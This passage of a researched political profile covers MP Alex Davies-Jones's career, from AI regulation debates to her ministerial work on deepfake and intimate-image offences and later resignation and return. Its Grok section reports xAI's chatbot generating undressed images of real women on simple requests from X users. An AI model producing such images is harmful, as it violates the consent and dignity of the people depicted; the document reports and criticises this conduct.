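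Labour ministers are now using a version of the argument that the Conservatives used against Davies-Jones in 2023, when Scully told her that "no country can tackle AI on its own". The argument has some force because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and could withhold them from a market of Britain's size. But the evidence that a law would lead them to do so is fairly weak. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a dedicated AI law and the UK does not, but even if that law explained the whole difference, it would have affected four releases in a hundred.

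The government has come closest to binding rules in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect services such as energy, water and health. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs on 12 October that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own systems (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026). A week later ministers tabled an amendment to help them find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with the detail to follow in secondary legislation (*UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, Telecompaper).

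Smith, who opposes the amendment, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, have their models tested and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Even on this reading, the law would apply to a developer because of who uses its model, which is closer to the 2023 White Paper's approach than to Labour's manifesto. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and at the end of the month Burnham was still promising to pass it.

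Davies-Jones has not been responsible for any of these decisions. She left the tech post seven months before the manifesto appeared, and AI regulation is not part of her work at the Ministry of Justice.

### Andrew Tate and the change of brief

Her next job drew on the part of the tech brief that dealt with the abuse of women. In January 2023 she had spoken at Prime Minister's Questions about the influence on schoolboys of Andrew Tate, an online influencer and self-described misogynist. She said that boys were being "brainwashed online by his deeply toxic messaging" and that teachers were having to write their own materials to re-educate them. She then received death and rape threats, which she reported to the police and spoke about publicly.

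The exchange extended the dispute over legal but harmful content to schools. A video telling boys that women should obey men may be legal. The Online Safety Bill still included duties to protect children, but it was not yet in force, and teachers were already dealing with the effects of such videos.

In February 2023 the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, who investigates complaints about MPs' conduct, found that Davies-Jones had broken the lobbying rules. She had asked a parliamentary question about the British Council after joining a trip to Japan that the organisation funded. The commissioner judged the breach "minor and inadvertent". Davies-Jones apologised, and the Commons Committee on Standards took no further action.

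Starmer reshuffled his team that September. Stephanie Peacock took over responsibility for gambling, and Davies-Jones became shadow minister for tech and digital economy. On 15 November the SNP forced a vote on calling for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza. Labour told its MPs to abstain, but 56 voted in favour. One of them, Jess Phillips, resigned as shadow minister for domestic violence and safeguarding to do so. Davies-Jones abstained, and on 27 November she took over Phillips's post.

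In the new role she spoke for Labour on domestic abuse and the protection of vulnerable people, opposite Laura Farris, the Conservative minister for victims and safeguarding. She held the role until the July 2024 election, then replaced Farris in government. She has also chaired the all-party parliamentary group on domestic abuse, an informal body of MPs and peers.

### The 2024 election and the dispute over Gaza

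Davies-Jones held Pontypridd on 4 July 2024 with 16,225 votes, over a thousand fewer than in 2019. Her share fell from 44.5% to 41.2%, but her majority over the runner-up rose from 5,887 to 8,402 because the second-place vote fell much further than hers. The Conservatives had come second in 2019 with 29.4%. In 2024 their vote collapsed, and Reform UK, the successor to the Brexit Party, came second with 7,823 votes, or 19.9%. The boundaries had also changed, so the two results do not cover quite the same area. Her larger majority therefore mainly reflected a divided opposition and is poor evidence that she had become more popular.

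Her abstention on Gaza became an issue in the campaign. Davies-Jones is a parliamentary supporter of Labour Friends of Israel, and local members of the Palestine Solidarity Campaign had already protested against her position. She withdrew from an election debate organised by the group and the National Education Union, saying that another candidate had made threats and that she was following police advice. The organisers cancelled the event.

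On 29 June, five days before the election, police arrested two women from the constituency. Davies-Jones had complained of intimidation after a video appeared online of them asking her why she had abstained. South Wales Police said the arrests were on suspicion of harassment, public order offences and criminal damage. Officers raided the women's homes, and bail conditions restricted what the women could say about the arrests on social media. A court found both women guilty of harassment in June 2025, but they had their convictions overturned on appeal that November.

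## Minister for victims: deepfake law, resignation and return, 2024–2026

Starmer made Davies-Jones minister for victims and tackling violence against women and girls on 9 July 2024, five days after the election. The post is at the Ministry of Justice, which runs the courts and is responsible for much of the criminal law. According to *Alex Davies-Jones MP*, the areas the post now covers include rape and other serious sexual offences, criminal injuries compensation, coroners and miscarriages of justice.

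The Ministry of Justice shares the work on violence against women with other departments. The Home Office is responsible for the police, and Jess Phillips, whose shadow post Davies-Jones had taken over in 2023, became its safeguarding minister. The technology department oversees the Online Safety Act. Ministers from all three departments can therefore contribute to a new deepfake law, which makes it easy to give any one of them too much credit.

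### How making a deepfake became a crime

When Davies-Jones took office, the Online Safety Act had already made it a crime in England and Wales to share, or threaten to share, a deepfake intimate image without consent. Making one of an adult was not a crime, so a man could create fake nudes of a colleague and keep them on his phone without breaking the law on intimate images.

On 7 January 2025, in *Intimate Image Abuse and Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, Davies-Jones told MPs that the coming Crime and Policing Bill would close this gap by making it an offence to create sexually explicit deepfakes, as Labour's manifesto had promised. Fifteen days later the government moved the offence to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already going through the Lords. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told the Women and Equalities Committee in *Government amendment at report stage* (2025) that the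 government had made the change because of the importance of the issue. Ministers were also under pressure from Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer who had introduced her own bill on the subject the previous September.

The government's first version was narrower than the law Parliament passed. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the maker wanted sexual gratification or meant to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim, so a defendant could have argued that he was only testing an app. Sackman also relied on existing law to deal with people who ask others to make the images. The final Act dropped the motive test and made it an offence to request an image, the same approach Owen's bill had taken. Davies-Jones announced the ban, but Owen has a good claim to have influenced the final law. The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access)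 Act including new intimate image-related offences*.

### What the offences cover

*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 138* (2025) makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do. The image has to look like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, which broadly means naked or partly naked, in underwear, doing something sexual or using the toilet. An obvious drawing does not count, and separate laws cover images of children. Editing a real photograph counts if the result shows something intimate that the original did not, so digitally removing someone's clothes would be an offence under this section, but brightening a genuine nude would not.

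A defendant who proves they had a reasonable excuse is not guilty. The government must review how this defence is working and publish the results by February 2028.

Creating or requesting an image carries up to six months in prison, a fine, or both. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) explained that only magistrates can try these offences. The maximum is low compared with those in the other countries Bailie examined. South Korea allows up to seven years for creating a sexual deepfake, and the Australian state of Victoria allows up to three. Magistrates' courts are usually quicker than jury trials, but six months is a short sentence for a long campaign against one woman. Prosecutors would probably need to add a charge such as stalking to get a heavier one.

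Prosecutors normally have six months from the date of an offence to bring a case before magistrates. Under the deepfake law they have up to three years, provided they start within six months of learning of enough evidence to prosecute. This is sensible, because a woman may not find out for a long time that someone has made an image of her.

Suppose A asks B to make a fake nude of C, and B refuses. If C did not consent to the request, and A had no reasonable grounds to think she did, A has committed the request offence even though no image exists, while B has committed no offence. If B had made the image, B would be guilty of creating it and A would still be guilty of requesting it. The request offence applies even if B lives abroad, and whether A asked B directly or posted the request on a forum. Accepting an offer from B also counts as a request, as does asking for a particular pose in an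 image that someone else has ordered.

The section does not mention chatbots. If A prompts a chatbot and receives a fake nude of C, the natural reading is that A created the image using the chatbot as a tool, much as A might have used Photoshop. SWGfL, an online safety charity, also describes prompting generative AI as a way of creating such images.

The law is harder to apply when A asks a chatbot and it refuses. The request offence covers requests to a "person or persons", and a chatbot is not a person. A prosecutor could argue that A was asking the company that runs the chatbot, since a company is a person in law, but this argument seems weak when nobody there reads the prompt. Charging A with an attempt would also be difficult, because English law generally has no offence of attempting a crime that only magistrates can try. A may therefore be guilty if a human refuses the request, but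 not if a chatbot does.

On X, however, people can publicly ask the chatbot Grok for an image by replying to a woman's post. The offence covers requests open to people generally, so a court might decide that it covers these replies even if Grok produces nothing.

### Grok and the delay

The creation and request offences did not take effect when the Act passed, because a minister first had to sign commencement regulations. When a peer asked in July 2025 when this would happen, the Ministry of Justice replied "in due course" (*Intimate Image Abuse*, 2025). The offences were still not in force at the end of December, when users of X were asking Grok, developed by Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs.

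In *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics sampled images that Grok had posted on X and found that about half of those from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. Users had not needed tricks to get round the system, and 83% of those making requests appeared to be men. Some of these images may not have been illegal under the new law, which covers images of people in underwear but less clearly those of people in bikinis.

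On 12 January 2026 Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. The same day Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, said the government would make it illegal for companies to supply tools for making deepfakes, as Fortune (2026) reported. X had by then restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Late on 14 January xAI limited image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown* (2026).

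Davies-Jones signed the regulations the next day. In *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026), she told Andy Slaughter, chair of the Justice Committee, that the offences would come into force on 6 February. She acknowledged the "intense public concern" of recent weeks and promised to keep the new law under review.

Critics had already accused the government of acting too slowly, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*. Levitt (2026), a justice minister in the Lords, gave the official explanation in *Intimate Image Abuse* on 19 January, saying that bringing in criminal offences by regulations leaves enough time to manage their impact. That is a fair reason for some delay, since police and prosecutors have to prepare for a new offence. It is less convincing for nearly seven months without a date, because ministers set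 one within days of the Grok row and brought the law into force only three weeks later. Davies-Jones's own government was now open to the "hurt first, fix later" charge she had made against the Conservatives.

The delay mattered because criminal offences do not apply to acts committed before the offences came into force. Anyone who made a deepfake with Grok in December or January cannot be guilty of creating it under section 138, although sharing it could still be a crime. But bringing the offences into force earlier would probably not have stopped Grok. They are aimed mainly at the people who make or request images, and xAI changed its product under pressure from regulators in several countries before the British offences took effect.

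The Online Safety Act already required X to deal with illegal intimate images, but it did not cover every chatbot. Ofcom pointed out in February that a chatbot could fall outside the Act if it was not part of a search engine, a service where users share content or a service that publishes pornography. Ministers said that month they would legislate to bring chatbots within the Act.

Enforcing the law against individual users has been difficult. *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (Felicity, 2026) reported that, by late September 2026, police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several Grok cases. Investigators had trouble tracing anonymous users, getting information from X and pursuing suspects overseas. One of the women affected was Jess Davies, a presenter and campaigner whom the government had quoted in support of its plans in January 2025.

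Police have had more success where a suspect left physical evidence. Tech Times UK's *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes the conviction of a man who stalked a childhood friend using fake accounts, threatening packages and AI-generated intimate images. She suspected a former partner until DNA evidence exposed her friend. The case is encouraging, but it is not good evidence that the creation offence is working, because it was a stalking investigation and an anonymous account on X would leave no DNA for police to find.

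### Secret photographs and nudification tools

In January 2025 Davies-Jones had also promised new offences of taking real intimate images without consent. The existing law covered upskirting and some kinds of voyeurism but had gaps. She gave the example of an abuser who photographs his partner in an intimate state to shock or humiliate her, which was not in itself a crime.

These offences stayed in the Crime and Policing Bill, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Schedule 13* contains a basic offence of taking an intimate photograph or film without consent, with a maximum of six months in prison. The maximum rises to two years if the person wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. The government's press release, *Government crackdown on explicit deepfakes*, had overstated the penalty for the basic offence by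 saying that anyone who took such an image would face up to two years. The schedule also makes it a crime to install equipment, such as a hidden camera, to take these images. It exempts ordinary family photographs of children and some medical images.

Ministers later added an offence of copying an intimate picture that someone has shared only temporarily, for instance by taking a screenshot of a photograph that disappears after a few seconds. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained the amendments to the opposition in February in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. Hanson was a minister at the Home Office, which was in charge of the Bill, and Levitt was a minister at the Ministry of Justice, which had announced the offences of taking images.

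None of the offences in the schedule was in force in late July 2026, more than eighteen months after Davies-Jones announced most of them. Until they take effect, the older voyeurism and upskirting laws apply, with the gaps she described.

The ban on nudification tools, which create fake nudes from ordinary photographs, came into force sooner, on 29 June, two months after Royal Assent. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a program or service for use in generating purported intimate images. The test is what a reasonable person would think the tool was for, so a developer cannot avoid liability by calling an undressing app entertainment. The maximum sentence is three years, six times the maximum for using such a tool to make an image. The longer sentence seems right, since one app can produce images of thousands of women.

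A general image generator is harder to judge because most of its uses are harmless. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using its product to make intimate images without consent. If the ban had been in force in January, xAI would have struggled to show this, because its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images in response to simple requests. But prosecutors would first have had to show that a reasonable person would regard Grok as a tool for making intimate images, and that xAI's offence fell within the reach of English law. The section extends to British companies acting abroad but has no equivalent rule for foreign companies.

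Managers who consent to their company's offence, or connive in it, are also guilty. Davies-Jones had argued for this kind of personal liability during the debates on the Online Safety Bill, but little connects her with this clause. Kendall announced the ban in January, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) provides the guidance for police, and Davies-Jones was out of government when the ban took effect.

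### Sentencing hearings and the Hillsborough Law

Davies-Jones took the Victims and Courts Bill through its Commons committee in June 2025. It lets judges order offenders to attend their sentencing hearings, after several murderers refused to face their victims' families. An offender who refuses can receive up to two more years in prison. Extra time does not deter someone who will never leave prison, so the Bill also allows punishments such as the loss of privileges. Another part restricts the parental rights of some child sex offenders. MPs passed the Bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Lords.

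Her post also covers the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law. It follows a long campaign by the families of the 97 Liverpool supporters who died after the 1989 crush at the Hillsborough football ground, which the police falsely blamed on the fans. The Bill would require public officials to be open and truthful with inquiries and inquests, with criminal penalties for serious breaches, and would give bereaved families more legal aid.

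The government introduced the bill in September 2025 but postponed its remaining Commons stages in January 2026, after families and Labour MPs objected to how the duty of candour would apply to the intelligence services. Ministers argued that the agencies have to protect secret information, while campaigners feared that agency chiefs could decide what an inquiry saw. Starmer had personally promised the law, and a junior minister could control neither that promise nor the dispute.

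### Resignation and return

Davies-Jones resigned on 12 May 2026, five days after Labour suffered losses in elections in Scotland, Wales and parts of England. She had been a minister for 22 months. Others also resigned from Starmer's government.

In June she criticised the government in a Commons speech over Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and convicted sex offender who died in 2019. The subject was awkward for Starmer, who had appointed Peter Mandelson, a friend of Epstein, as ambassador to Washington and sacked him in September 2025. Watt and McAlpine (2026), in *Burnham 'looking into' conducting Epstein inquiry, says victims minister*, reported for the BBC that Davies-Jones accused Starmer's government of failing to listen to survivors. She told MPs that people whose lives Epstein had devastated were too often a footnote. She made these criticisms after leaving office, so they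 do not by themselves explain her resignation.

Burnham gave her the job back on 22 July, ten weeks after she left. By September she was working under a new Justice Secretary, Alex Norris. His party conference speech dealt with prisons, reoffending and the criminal justice system (Norris, 2026, *Alex Norris addresses party conference for the first time as Justice Secretary*).

Davies-Jones had raised the possibility of a public inquiry with Burnham and the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, when they discussed her return. In early August she told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Burnham was "looking into" an inquiry into Epstein's activities in Britain and had agreed to meet victims. Ministers were also considering whether it could cover many women's allegations of sexual abuse by Mohamed Al Fayed, the former owner of Harrods.

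By her account, this was more than survivors had got from Starmer. But she did not promise an inquiry, saying only that the government was reviewing "what is possible". Unlike a meeting with the Prime Minister, a statutory inquiry could compel witnesses to give evidence.
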